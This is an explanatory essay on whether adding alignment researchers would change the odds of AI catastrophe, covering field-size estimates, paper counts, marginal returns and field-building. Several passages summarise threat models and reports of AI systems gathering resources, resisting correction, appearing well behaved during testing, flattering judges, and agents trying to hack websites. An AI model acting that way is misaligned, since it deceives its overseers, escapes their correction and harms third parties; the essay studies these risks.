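# Would more alignment researchers change how advanced AI turns out?

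## What would it mean for more alignment researchers to change outcomes?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that aims to prevent serious harm from AI and also includes evaluation, security, policy and governance. Funders spend a good deal of money on courses, fellowships and grants that bring people into alignment research. They do so on the assumption that a larger field makes a catastrophe less likely, but people who know the field well disagree about whether it does.

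In this dispute, "outcome" means whether advanced AI leads to catastrophe, and changing the outcome means changing the probability of that catastrophe. A researcher who makes a chatbot more polite or writes a widely cited paper changes the outcome only if the work changes that probability.

### Why alignment might fail, and what could follow

Developers train a modern AI system on enormous amounts of text, reward some of its outputs and penalise others, and then examine the resulting behaviour, rather than programming that behaviour line by line. Sometimes the reward is a poor stand-in for the goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the risks from general-purpose AI, describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback became more persuasive to the people judging their answers, but no more accurate. A system can also learn the wrong lesson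 from a suitable reward. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Long-term alignment concerns systems more capable than people, whose mistakes nobody may be able to see. Developers usually make today's products behave by having people rate a model's outputs and training it towards the outputs they liked. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner (2023) asks what happens when a future model proposes a business plan so complicated that no human can tell whether it breaks the law. Worse, the model might propose a design for its own, more powerful successor, with a safety scheme that nobody could check either. Asking the model whether the scheme works wouldn't help, because the model's honesty is in doubt.

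People disagree about how sharply alignment research differs from ordinary product work. The forum post *PSA* claimed that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent systems, and it mostly left out "production alignment" (getting current models to behave). One researcher replied that many lessons from supervising and testing current models will probably carry over to stronger ones, and that it stretches the definition to say such work is not alignment. Others answered that a method may succeed on today's models only because those models are weak. Any count of alignment researchers depends on whether it includes people who work on production alignment.

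*Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sets out a case for expecting catastrophe. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build systems that carry out long, complex plans. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach after somebody has switched the system off or changed its goals. So a system whose goals differ from its developers' has reason to gather resources, resist correction, and look well behaved during testing. If it is capable enough, it may succeed, and people would then have no way to take back control. Developers might still release such a system because they believe it is safe or because a rival is close behind. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, adds that rushing to beat rivals makes a harmful superintelligence more likely, because developers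 only need to work out how to build it, whereas for an aligned one they must also work out how to align it.

Every step of this argument is open to challenge. Some experts think human extinction is plausible, while others think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. According to 80,000 Hours, when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked reviewers in 2021 for the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, their answers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents running inside the leading companies have already tried to hack government websites and other firms, and quotes leaders of those companies conceding that alignment remains unsolved. People could still contain those incidents, and much of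 the disagreement among experts is about whether they are early signs of one that people could not contain.

### From headcount to outcome

New researchers do not lower the probability of catastrophe by turning up. Their effect has to pass along a chain of five links:

1. People become research effort.
2. Effort becomes results.
3. Results bear on the hard problems.
4. Developers adopt the results in time.
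5. Adoption changes what happens.

Effort is measured in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person working full time. Four volunteers who each work quarter-time add up to one FTE, though they count as four people in a headcount. Newcomers also take up senior researchers' time. A senior researcher who spends one day in five supervising them has four days left for research.

Adoption is a separate step because few companies train the most capable systems, and a result that never reaches them protects nobody. One participant in the discussion of *PSA* pointed out that these companies have grown and now share much less, which leaves outsiders with less influence and often without access to the largest models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies can face pressure to invest less in safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop. Adoption may also have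 to happen quite soon. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the companies themselves expect AI agents to be developing their own successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028.

Even prompt adoption of alignment research might not change the outcome. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that misalignment is only one way people could lose control of AI. A society might hand its decisions one by one to obedient machines until it could no longer take them back, or somebody might deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control. More alignment researchers could also make the outcome worse. Soares, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, thinks most research that helps people point an AI at a goal probably also helps them build more capable AI, and sooner.

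A charity could truthfully report that it had added forty alignment researchers without having changed the probability of catastrophe. Suppose it pays forty newcomers to spend a year building a lie detector for AI models. Half might leave for ordinary software jobs, while the rest take up so much of their supervisors' time that total research effort does not rise. If they do complete the work, they might find that another team published the same results months earlier. A new detector might work only on models too weak to notice that they are being tested, or it might work on every model but reach the company that needs it a month after the company has released its model. Even if the company installs the detector in time, catches a dishonest model and retrains it, a rival without a detector could release one just as dangerous.

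Real links seldom fail completely. If half the value gets through each of the five, about 3% (1/32) reaches the end. By the same arithmetic, raising the share that gets through the weakest link from a tenth to a fifth doubles the effect of everyone else's work. These figures are rough because the links are not independent. For example, companies adopt a sufficiently good result without being pushed, as the participant who doubted outsiders' influence also acknowledged.

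### The next person and the average person

Even if the chain holds, it is easy to overestimate how much one more researcher would contribute. The most common mistake is to divide a field's achievements by the number of people in it.

*Thinking at the margin*, a glossary entry from Effective Altruism Concepts, describes a case in which the next person adds 5 units of value while the average stays close to 10. Suppose a hundred researchers produce 1,000 units, or 10 each, and one more researcher raises the total to 1,005. The average effect is now about 9.95, but the newcomer added only 5, which is the marginal effect. Someone deciding whether to join, or whether to pay for another position, should use the marginal effect rather than the average.

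The marginal effect is lower because of diminishing returns. The first researchers take the easiest problems and the best ideas, and later ones work on what is left, so each added unit of effort achieves less than the one before. The first version of *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, a post that tries to quantify the value of such a career, divided the field's chance of averting disaster by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that this ignored diminishing returns, and thought a field of 500 people would have well over half the chance of a field of 1,000.

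The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If our newcomer, who is worth 5 units, takes a job that would otherwise have gone to an applicant worth 4, the field gains only 1 unit, or more if the rejected applicant finds useful safety work elsewhere. The standard illustration is a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations in a post that another surgeon would have filled. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gave this argument less weight than the organisation had before, because a skilled job often stays empty when the best candidate turns it down. Whether a new alignment researcher mostly displaces someone else or fills a job that would have stayed empty depends on whether the field is short of jobs or short of suitable people.

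### One more researcher, twice as many, a hundred times as many

"Would more researchers help?" can be about one person's career, doubling the field, or expanding it tenfold or a hundredfold. People conflate these questions, and an answer to one is poor evidence about the others.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the expected benefits of working on it should often grow with the logarithm of the resources, so each doubling adds about the same expected benefit. If the work required might be ten person-years or ten thousand, each doubling of effort has a similar chance of being the one that solves the problem. As a purely illustrative example, if doubling a field of 1,000 full-time-equivalent researchers lowered the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, doubling it again to 4,000 would lower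 it by about one more.

| Change to a field of 1,000 FTE | Fall in the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One more person | 0.0014 percentage points |
| Twice the size | 1 percentage point |
| Ten times the size | 3.3 percentage points |
| A hundred times the size | 6.6 percentage points |

Doubling the field means adding a thousand people, and each contributes to the result even though one person's share looks negligible. The first of them adds about twice as much as the last. At the other end of the table, growing from 10,000 researchers to 100,000 takes 90,000 more people and gains no more than growing from 1,000 to 10,000.

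Some problems don't follow this pattern. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a heap of rubbish in the yard, where each additional payment to haulers removes about as much as the last. It also allows for problems that no amount of effort can solve because a solution would violate the laws of nature.

The model is also weakest at the two ends of the table, one extra researcher and a hundredfold expansion, which is where people most want to use it. A single researcher may be far from average: if nine in ten produce 1 unit each and the tenth produces 91, the average is 10 but the typical researcher produces 1. Newcomers who cannot tell which they will be should expect something nearer the average, as the post on career value argues, and revise that estimate once they have evidence about themselves. A hundredfold expansion would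 change the field's makeup as well as its size. Aschenbrenner had in mind billion-dollar projects staffed by the best machine-learning researchers, modelled on the crash programme for covid vaccines. Another commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* thought that returns might increase over some range, because a brilliant researcher who could never solve the problem alone might solve it with a whole organisation around them. Nobody has tried an expansion that large, and extrapolating a smooth curve from small numbers of researchers is no substitute for that evidence.

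### Who thinks what

People who think the number of researchers matters greatly can argue, as Aschenbrenner does, that so little effort has gone into alignment that slow progress is almost no evidence that the problem can't be solved. Others expect a few exceptional people to produce most of the value, so they think it matters who joins rather than how many do, though McAleese points out that the best member of a larger pool will tend to be better. A third view is that something other than the number of researchers limits progress, such as access to the largest models, the supply of experienced supervisors, or the years that some lines of thought take no matter how many people pursue them.

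The last position, held by both pessimists and optimists, is that factors beyond the reach of research settle the outcome. One reader replied to Aschenbrenner that alignment is probably impossible even in principle, because human beings, companies and states have conflicting interests, so only slowing or stopping AI development can help. That objection applies most strongly to the goal of aligning AI with humanity as a whole. Another reader answered that a system that did what almost any psychologically normal person wanted would still be an acceptable result for humans. Optimists such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI systems to remain tools under human control. If either camp is right, another thousand alignment researchers will make very little difference to whether there is a catastrophe.

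## How many people work on alignment, and how fast is the number growing?

There is no register of alignment researchers. The most detailed estimate, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), puts the whole AI safety field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025. About 600 of them did technical research, and about 500 did policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. In 2022, McAleese had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical. These figures are too high for alignment alone, which is only part of AI safety, but most of their other known errors make them too low.

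### Counting organisations

McAleese listed every AI safety organisation he could find and estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each one had. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess. His technical list has 67 active organisations. The largest are the UK's AI Security Institute (50 FTEs); Anthropic (40); METR (31), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do; and Google DeepMind and the research group Apart (30 each). Many of the others are university groups of ten people or fewer, and a few consist of one person.

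McAleese fitted a curve to the totals for 2010 to 2025 and found that technical FTEs grew by 21% a year, which doubles the workforce in a little over three and a half years. This rate is less reliable than the 2025 total because he had no staff figures for earlier years. He assumed that each organisation had always been its present size, so his totals include 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. One reader who had been around the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that the model was too high. Overestimating the early years makes growth look slower than it was. His 2022 model, in which organisations grew steadily from almost nothing, gave 28% a year, and the rise from 300 to 600 in three years works out at 26%.

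The non-technical figure rose fivefold over the same three years, partly because McAleese counted more generously. He counted four or five people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute with broad interests in AI and society, in 2022 and 25 in 2025. Someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of those 25 deal with the risks of very advanced AI. Some of the growth was real, though. The number of researchers who list "AI governance" among their interests on Google Scholar rose from 45 to more than 300.

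### People the count leaves out

McAleese's estimates for the largest AI companies surprised several readers. He estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI only 15. He based these estimates on the companies' research agendas and publications, counting teams that do technical safety full-time, and conceded that they might be too low. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people.

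A newer count of the companies alone was far higher. For a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) asked the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai to find safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles and identified 373 people, 119 of them at Anthropic. It defined safety staff broadly, including people who keep systems secure or protect users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounty programs. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the estimates too low, though none of them would supply a better figure. Anthropic added that safety work is spread across all its key teams.

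Replacing McAleese's count of 85 with Glass.ai's 373 for the same companies raises his total number of technical researchers from about 600 to about 900. This substitution is crude because some of the 373 would not meet his definition of a technical researcher.

McAleese's count also underrepresents universities. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that it covered only organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it missed academics who work on safety under another name and many Chinese groups. The researcher said the centre itself had about 18 technical staff, compared with McAleese's figure of 10. McAleese accepted the general point. For example, a language-model researcher who spends half the week on alignment methods and half on ordinary benchmarks should count as half an FTE but is missing from his total.

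Another reader noticed that McAleese keeps raising his estimates of the field's past size. In 2022 he estimated that it had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 he had raised that figure to more than 100. If he tends to discover people years after they start, his present total is probably too low as well, and the reader suggested adding 50 to 100%. McAleese answered that he had added organisations to the list and changed his assumption about how organisations grow. Only the first change supports the reader's explanation. Since the company figures and the missing academics also suggest an undercount, 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs is a more believable range for late 2025 than 600.

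No comparable count exists for 2026, and people who plan training programmes were still asking for one in the spring. Organisers of research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate this year, but it is uncertain how many of them will go on to do safety research.

### Counting papers

A project completed in 2026 used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. The model read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, under AI safety.

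The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of accepted papers) to 101 in 2023 (1.5%) and 999 in 2026 (8.3%). The 2026 figures don't yet include NeurIPS. Between 2019 and 2025, the last complete year, safety papers roughly doubled every year, while all other papers grew by about 27% a year.

| Subject | What the work involves | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model | 657 |
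| Alignment training | Training models to behave as intended | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Making models withstand inputs designed to fool them | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find their weaknesses | 286 |
| Safeguards | Blocking harmful requests and outputs | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems whose work people struggle to check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing whether models could do serious harm | 55 |
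| Monitoring | Watching models for signs of trouble while they run | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | Studying risks from systems that interact | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | Studying models that mislead people | 34 |
| Agent foundations | Developing the theory of goal-directed systems | 27 |
| Policy and governance | Studying rules and institutions for AI | 26 |
| Five smaller subjects | Control, forecasting, model organisms, biological risk and AI welfare | 27 |

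A paper's title and abstract are weak evidence of what it contributes. The boundary between safety and neighbouring fields is unclear, and an abstract may mention safety even if the experiments have little to do with any serious risk. The project's creators wanted to score each paper for its relevance to existential risk, but language models did this badly and human judges sometimes disagreed. So the 999 papers from 2026 include some that are of little value to alignment researchers.

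Many safety researchers publish through workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts, so much of the field's output is also missing from the conferences. This includes most control research, which looks for ways to prevent harm even from a misaligned model. It accounts for only 9 conference papers in eight years, although McAleese counted 10 full-time equivalents at Redwood Research, an organisation he classes under control.

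About 85% of the growth in safety papers between 2019 and 2026 appears to have come from outside the dedicated safety community. The project's creators searched the papers' full texts for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, which included the big AI companies. They found a link in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose full text they could retrieve. They estimate that the search missed about a tenth of affiliations, but correcting for that would barely change the result. They concluded that field-builders should try to improve the quality and relevance of work by researchers who are already interested, rather than only increasing the number of papers and people.

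### Why the two measures disagree

McAleese's figures suggest a workforce growing by a fifth or a quarter each year, while the number of safety papers has been doubling. Both can be right, because the two counts measure different things. A doctoral student who spends four months on a paper about tricking chatbots, then goes back to making models faster, adds a safety paper but isn't included in McAleese's total. That total does include someone who tests models full-time for a year at a non-profit, even if they publish the results on its website instead of in a conference paper.

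The organisational count comes closer to measuring how many people work on safety as their job. The paper count shows how widely mainstream machine learning researchers have taken up the subject, and it includes work that no safety funder paid for. But it is a poor guide to total effort, because a paper may take two people a month or ten people a year, and researchers may now describe as safety some work they would have done anyway.

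The size of the field matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for more researchers. A hundred newcomers would enlarge a field of 600 by 17%, but if academics outside the usual organisations bring the true total to 2,000, the same hundred would enlarge it by only 5%. If each doubling of the field brings the same benefit, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, the hundred newcomers would be worth roughly a third as much in the larger field as in the smaller one.

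### Alignment alone

Both measures cover AI safety broadly, and both shrink quickly under a narrower definition. Of the 2,328 conference papers, 1,353 deal with interpretability, alignment training, scalable oversight, scheming, agent foundations, control or model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it). Someone who regards interpretability as a separate science would count only 696. Also excluding alignment training, on the view that getting current models to behave is ordinary product work, leaves 239, about a tenth of the original total.

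The same exercise is harder with McAleese's list because he gave each organisation a single label. Excluding the organisations he classes under evaluation, security or forecasting reduces the total from 604 technical FTEs to about 480. The organisations he labels as agent foundations, theoretical research or control have only 23 FTEs. That understates the number of people doing such work, since he counts all 40 of Anthropic's researchers under interpretability and puts another 190 FTEs in a miscellaneous category. Claims that only a few dozen people work on the hardest part of the problem may be based on counts like this, and they are compatible with a field of a thousand people.

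### Compared with capabilities research

Estimates of the capabilities workforce are even less reliable. In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared about 100 technical safety researchers with more than 100,000 people working on capabilities. McAleese thought the second number was far too high because he would count only people who advance the state of the art. A graduate student who applies an existing model to crop yields, for example, is an AI researcher but does little to bring superhuman systems closer.

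Looking only at the companies that build the most capable models avoids that problem, but many of their employees sell the product, run data centres or do the accounts. The 373 safety staff that Mint reports come from a combined workforce of more than 11,000, or one for roughly every 28 other employees. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found that research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. These are jobs the companies want to fill, so they may understate research's share of existing staff. If a fifth of the 11,000 were researchers, including all 373 safety staff, there would be about five capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. If a third were, there would be about nine.

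| Safety side | Other side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's 100 researchers, 2022 | More than 100,000 on capabilities | 1 to 1,000 or more |
| 373 staff at four companies | All other staff there | 1 to 28 |
| 373 staff at four companies | Other researchers, if a fifth to a third of all staff do research | 1 to 5, up to 1 to 9 |
| 999 conference papers, 2026 | All other accepted papers | 1 to 11 |

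The third row is the most relevant comparison because these companies build advanced AI. One safety researcher to every five to ten others is a defensible guess, but it depends on an assumed share of researchers that no company has confirmed. Glass.ai also defines safety work broadly, which makes the ratio look better than it would for alignment alone. None of these headcounts include the AI agents that now do part of the research in both groups.

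The companies have grown faster than McAleese's safety organisations. Anthropic had around 40 people in April 2022, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). By the end of September 2026 it had about 5,300, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That amounts to roughly tripling every year for more than four years. OpenAI more than doubled within a year, from 375 people to 770, as The Information reported. Companies are hard to compare because many of OpenAI's employees do support jobs whose equivalents at Google may not count as AI staff, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Growth in total staff also exaggerates growth in research when so much of the hiring is for sales.

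A reader of McAleese's post estimated that the capabilities workforce grows by 30 to 40% a year, compared with McAleese's estimate of 21% for technical safety. If capabilities grew by 35% a year and both rates held for five years, the number of safety researchers per capabilities researcher would fall by about 40%. In academic machine learning, however, safety has gained ground, with its share of conference papers rising more than twentyfold since 2019. Outsiders can't tell whether the same is true at the leading companies, because none of them publishes yearly counts of its safety researchers.

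## What is the argument that the number of researchers matters?

The case for recruiting more alignment researchers rests on four claims:

1. Misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Few people are working to prevent it.
3. Research can make it less likely.
4. More researchers would get more of that research done.

Any of these could be false while the others are true. Someone who fears a catastrophe and agrees that the field is tiny may still think the problem has no solution, or that another thousand people would mostly hinder one another.

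### Few people work on it

Aschenbrenner's 2023 essay, a well-known statement of the argument, compared about 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people doing machine-learning research. The first figure matches McAleese's estimate for 2022. The second was a guess that drew on one machine-learning conference's attendance of 30,000. Aschenbrenner also counted about seven people on the OpenAI team working on alignment for systems too capable for humans to supervise, in a company of about 400. Both fields have grown a great deal since then, so these figures are out of date.

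The size of the alignment field and its ratio to capabilities research matter for different reasons. With diminishing returns, each new researcher adds more to a small field than to a large one. The number of capabilities researchers doesn't change that, but it affects how much time alignment researchers have. A field that doubles in size can still fall behind if AI companies reach superhuman systems in half the time.

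Neglect alone is no reason to join a field, because people may avoid it when the work is futile, as with perpetual-motion machines. The argument therefore needs another explanation for why alignment is neglected. One is that the subject is young. Only a few dozen people worked full-time on risks from advanced AI in 2017, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours' guide to careers in recruiting and training people. Another is that safety organisations can't match the millions of dollars AI companies can pay people to speed up progress. Aschenbrenner also thought that OpenAI wanted to hire more alignment researchers but could find few great ones.

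### Research can make progress on it

Aschenbrenner was optimistic because he saw alignment turning into an experimental science. By 2023 researchers could test ideas on capable models, whereas five years earlier they had relied mostly on thought experiments. He pointed to a prototype method for detecting whether a model is being honest. The method did not depend on people judging the model's answers, so it might keep working when the answers became too hard for people to judge.

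His other argument is that too little effort has gone into alignment for slow progress to be evidence that it can't be solved. This is a fair reply to pessimists, but it doesn't support optimism, because so little effort can't show that alignment is possible either. Researchers' estimates of how far off a solution is don't help much. Wilbur Wright, for example, thought powered flight was fifty years away two years before he flew.

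By 2025 there was some evidence of progress. The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) thought that researchers had many more well-defined problems to work on than a few years before, though it also wrote that no known technical method is reliable for systems beyond human level.

### More people can take separate parts

The simplest argument that more researchers would bring more progress is that they can divide the work, though they could also end up duplicating it. UK AISI's plan depends on this division of labour. Its team takes a proposed alignment method and writes out the argument that would show it to be safe, known as a safety case. The team then looks for steps that nobody can yet defend and funds specialists to work on them, including people from other fields who have never worked on alignment.

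One such method is debate, in which developers train AI systems to argue under rules meant to make honest, accurate answers win. A developer relying on debate would have to show that the systems had learned to debate well, that the rules reward correct answers, that the systems' behaviour stays the same after release, and that being right most of the time is safe enough. A complexity theorist could work on the rules, which may let a dishonest debater quickly build an argument so tangled that an honest one would need impossibly long to refute it. A cognitive scientist could study the mistakes that human judges reliably make at the same time, without waiting for the theorist's results.

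UK AISI's team judged that most of its open questions were separable in this way, and that existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists. UK AISI has also sorted research questions by academic discipline so that outsiders can find ones they are equipped to answer. McAleese similarly suggested in 2022 that if researchers broke hard problems into parts, many moderately talented people might match a few exceptional ones.

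The team concedes that many problems on its list are still too vague to work on. One reader doubted that researchers could isolate human error, because accounting for it fully might be as big a problem as alignment itself. A team member replied that they would make the narrower assumption that judges are wrong about some small, unknown share of questions, and that the rules of debate should detect when those mistakes could change the answer.

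A safety case also depends on every one of its steps. If a hundred newcomers settle nine of the ten steps in a safety case, developers still can't rely on the method, and the remaining step may be one that only a handful of people understand.

### More people can try rival approaches

Dividing up a plan helps only if the plan is any good. Aschenbrenner went through the main approaches of 2023 and doubted nearly all of them. He thought mathematical theory was too remote from real models, reverse-engineering a model would probably take too long if superhuman AI came soon, and training on human ratings would fail once people could no longer judge the answers. The plan he found most plausible was to have AI systems help people supervise more capable ones, but he thought this might well fail too.

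When nobody knows which approach will work, a larger field can try more of them. Suppose each approach has an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 40% with ten approaches and 64% with twenty. The researchers' work is a reasonable bet even if most of them fail.

But real approaches aren't independent. If all twenty depend on one assumption that is as likely to be false as true, the chance of success can't exceed 50%, no matter how many people join. Newcomers also need guidance and a salary, so they often join existing projects. A field that grows tenfold may end up with ten teams on each old approach and hardly any new approaches. A second team on the same approach may catch the first team's mistakes, but it does less to protect against the approach itself being wrong.

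### A larger pool may have a better best researcher

It may take an exceptional person to solve alignment. A larger field is then more likely to include such a person, even if most of its members contribute nothing. If the decisive idea requires one-in-a-thousand ability, a hundred random recruits have about a 10% chance of including someone that able, while a thousand have about a 63% chance.

How much a larger field raises the ability of its best researcher depends on how ability is distributed. Under a normal distribution, or bell curve, the best of 100 random draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 above it. On a scale like that of an IQ test, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, having ten times as many people raises the best score from about 138 to about 149, a gain of only 8%.

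Research output may be far more uneven than test scores. If it is heavy-tailed, a few researchers produce most of the total, and the best researcher in a larger group can be many times better than the best in a smaller one.

| How output varies between people | Gain in the best researcher's output, from 100 people to 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Normal: mean 100, standard deviation 15 | About 8% |
| Log-normal: each standard deviation of ability multiplies output by 2.7 | About double |
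| Pareto: the top fifth produce four-fifths of the total | About seven times |

80,000 Hours says that talent is often heavy-tailed, and that safety organisations may see a large gap between their best and second-best applicants. That fits the lower rows better than the top one, but nobody has measured the distribution among alignment researchers. The case for building a large field to find one outstanding person is therefore much less certain than the arithmetic suggests.

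### The best may already have joined

These calculations treat newcomers as random draws from the same population as existing researchers. If the most able people joined first, a larger field gains much less. For example, if the first 100 members are the best 100 of an eventual 1,000, the other 900 don't raise the maximum.

Something similar may have happened across American research. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, while researchers' share of the workforce tripled. They infer ability from earnings. Researchers who moved to other graduate jobs earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people at the edge of the profession are less able than its average member. They attribute most of the fall to the expansion of college education. They also cite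 Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, who found that the average IQ of new doctoral students in Denmark dropped substantially when a 2002 policy change expanded enrolment.

If the number of researchers tripled while the overall workforce stayed the same size, and their average ability halved, their total ability would still rise by about half. But if the original researchers were as able as before, the added ones would have, on average, only about a quarter of their ability. These estimates depend on a model in which pay reflects skill. They are also averages, so one of the added researchers could still be better than any of the original ones.

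Alignment may have selected researchers less efficiently than American research did. In its early years, joining depended heavily on having heard of the problem and being willing to work on something that sounded eccentric. Aschenbrenner remarked that the seven people researching alignment at OpenAI were not its most celebrated researchers. Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) collects accounts from people who might easily have done something else. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, had been fairly sure he would go into finance and nearly took a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street, but a careers call helped change his mind.

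Bergal acknowledges that she chose her examples selectively, but they show that the field nearly missed some able people, so it has presumably missed others. That was a better argument for recruiting in 2020 than it is today. Nearly everyone in machine learning has now heard of AI risk, and many of those who don't work on it have chosen not to.

### Recruiting researchers instead of being one

Bergal makes grants at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, where her team gave more than $150 million in 2025 to projects that bring people into the field. She argues that this work, known as field-building, can achieve more than research. Suppose you could spend a little time either doing research yourself or persuading an equally talented friend to do it for the rest of their life. Persuading the friend would add almost a whole second career to your own. This multiplier argument depends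 on how good your own research would have been and how easily you can persuade people of similar talent.

As evidence that persuasion works, Bergal cites a 2023 survey by her team. The 329 respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and included employees of AI companies, staff of research and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The team asked them, without suggesting answers, to list the four most important influences on their careers. Some answered "my partner" or "inherent curiosity", but 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team funded. University groups came first, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20% and effective altruism conferences at 12%.

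Bergal warns that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do field-building themselves. Because a funder was asking the questions, respondents may have had its grantees in mind, and some may hope for its money. The funder also has an interest in the result. Most of the influences date from 2020 to 2022, before several of today's programmes had grown. Only 2% of respondents named MATS, now one of the leading research fellowships.

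Another weakness of the survey as evidence for the multiplier is that it reached people who had entered the field or seemed about to, but not those who attended the same events and chose other careers. Respondents who named an influence might also have entered the field without it. Julian Hazell, a colleague of Bergal's, credits a grant and a fellowship with getting him into AI governance much faster, but thinks he would probably have got there anyway. On that account, the programmes gave the field more of his time, which is valuable, but not his whole career. The 60% is therefore good evidence that field-building reaches people who later do this work, but weak evidence about how many people it adds to the field.

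80,000 Hours tries to estimate how many people BlueDot Impact, a team of seven that runs AI safety courses, has added to the field. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now work in the field full-time. If the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, or about 14 per staff member. But the 10% is an assumption. At 1%, the total falls to about ten careers, and staff who could have done good research themselves would have added very little to the field by running courses instead. The figure of nearly 1,000 is also close to McAleese's count of 1,100 for the entire field in 2025, so either BlueDot defines safety jobs more broadly than he does or his count is much too low.

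Recruitment can also do harm. Bergal mentions projects that misrepresent the ideas, alienate potential allies, or give influence to people who make the field worse, and some recruits later move to capabilities work. She believes the benefits have been considerably larger. She would like many of the people now joining leading safety organisations to found or join field-building organisations instead, though she has no rigorous way of comparing the two options.

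The multiplier argument can't settle whether more alignment researchers would change the outcome, because it assumes a value for each researcher and multiplies it. If one researcher's work changes nothing, the work of ten such researchers changes nothing either. One reader of Bergal's post thought that most current alignment work is useless and that a little more of it would be unlikely to make a big difference. But the reader also thought that people in the field do good, mostly by helping others understand the stakes. On that view, field-building can be worth funding even if the research is not.

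### Comparisons with large scientific projects

Aschenbrenner wanted alignment projects on the scale of the moon landing. People who share his ambition can point to cases in which thousands of researchers together solved a hard technical problem. The Human Genome Project is one of the best documented. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences set its original goals in 1988, and between 1990 and 2003 thousands of people at 20 institutions in six countries worked out the order of the chemical letters in human DNA. According to NHGRI, the American institute that helped lead the project, it cost roughly $3 billion and finished two years early.

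Sequencing the human genome suited a large workforce because the work divided cleanly. Different centres could sequence different stretches of DNA, and everyone agreed on how to judge the result. NHGRI's *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Describes Finished Human Genome Sequence* (2004), which announced a paper with more than 2,800 authors, gives an error rate of one letter in 100,000, ten times better than the original goal. Even so, a large workforce was not enough by itself. The project's leaders also deliberately invested in new technology, and teams greatly improved the sequencing method as they went.

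The project also left gaps in the sequence that adding people could not close. The 2000 draft had about 150,000 gaps, and the finished sequence still had 341. NHGRI explained in 2004 that closing those 341 would take further research and new technologies rather than industrial-scale effort. A different consortium filled the last of them in 2022, nineteen years after the project ended.

Some alignment questions can be divided among researchers, as stretches of DNA were divided among the sequencing centres. A theorist can prove or disprove a precise claim about debate without knowing how the rest of the safety case will turn out, and several hundred more theorists could work on such claims at once. But alignment as a whole can't yet be divided this way, because nobody has a complete list of what it requires, or an agreed test that would show whether a system more capable than people is aligned.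 The genome's planners could say in 1988 what a finished sequence would be, and they could measure how close they were.

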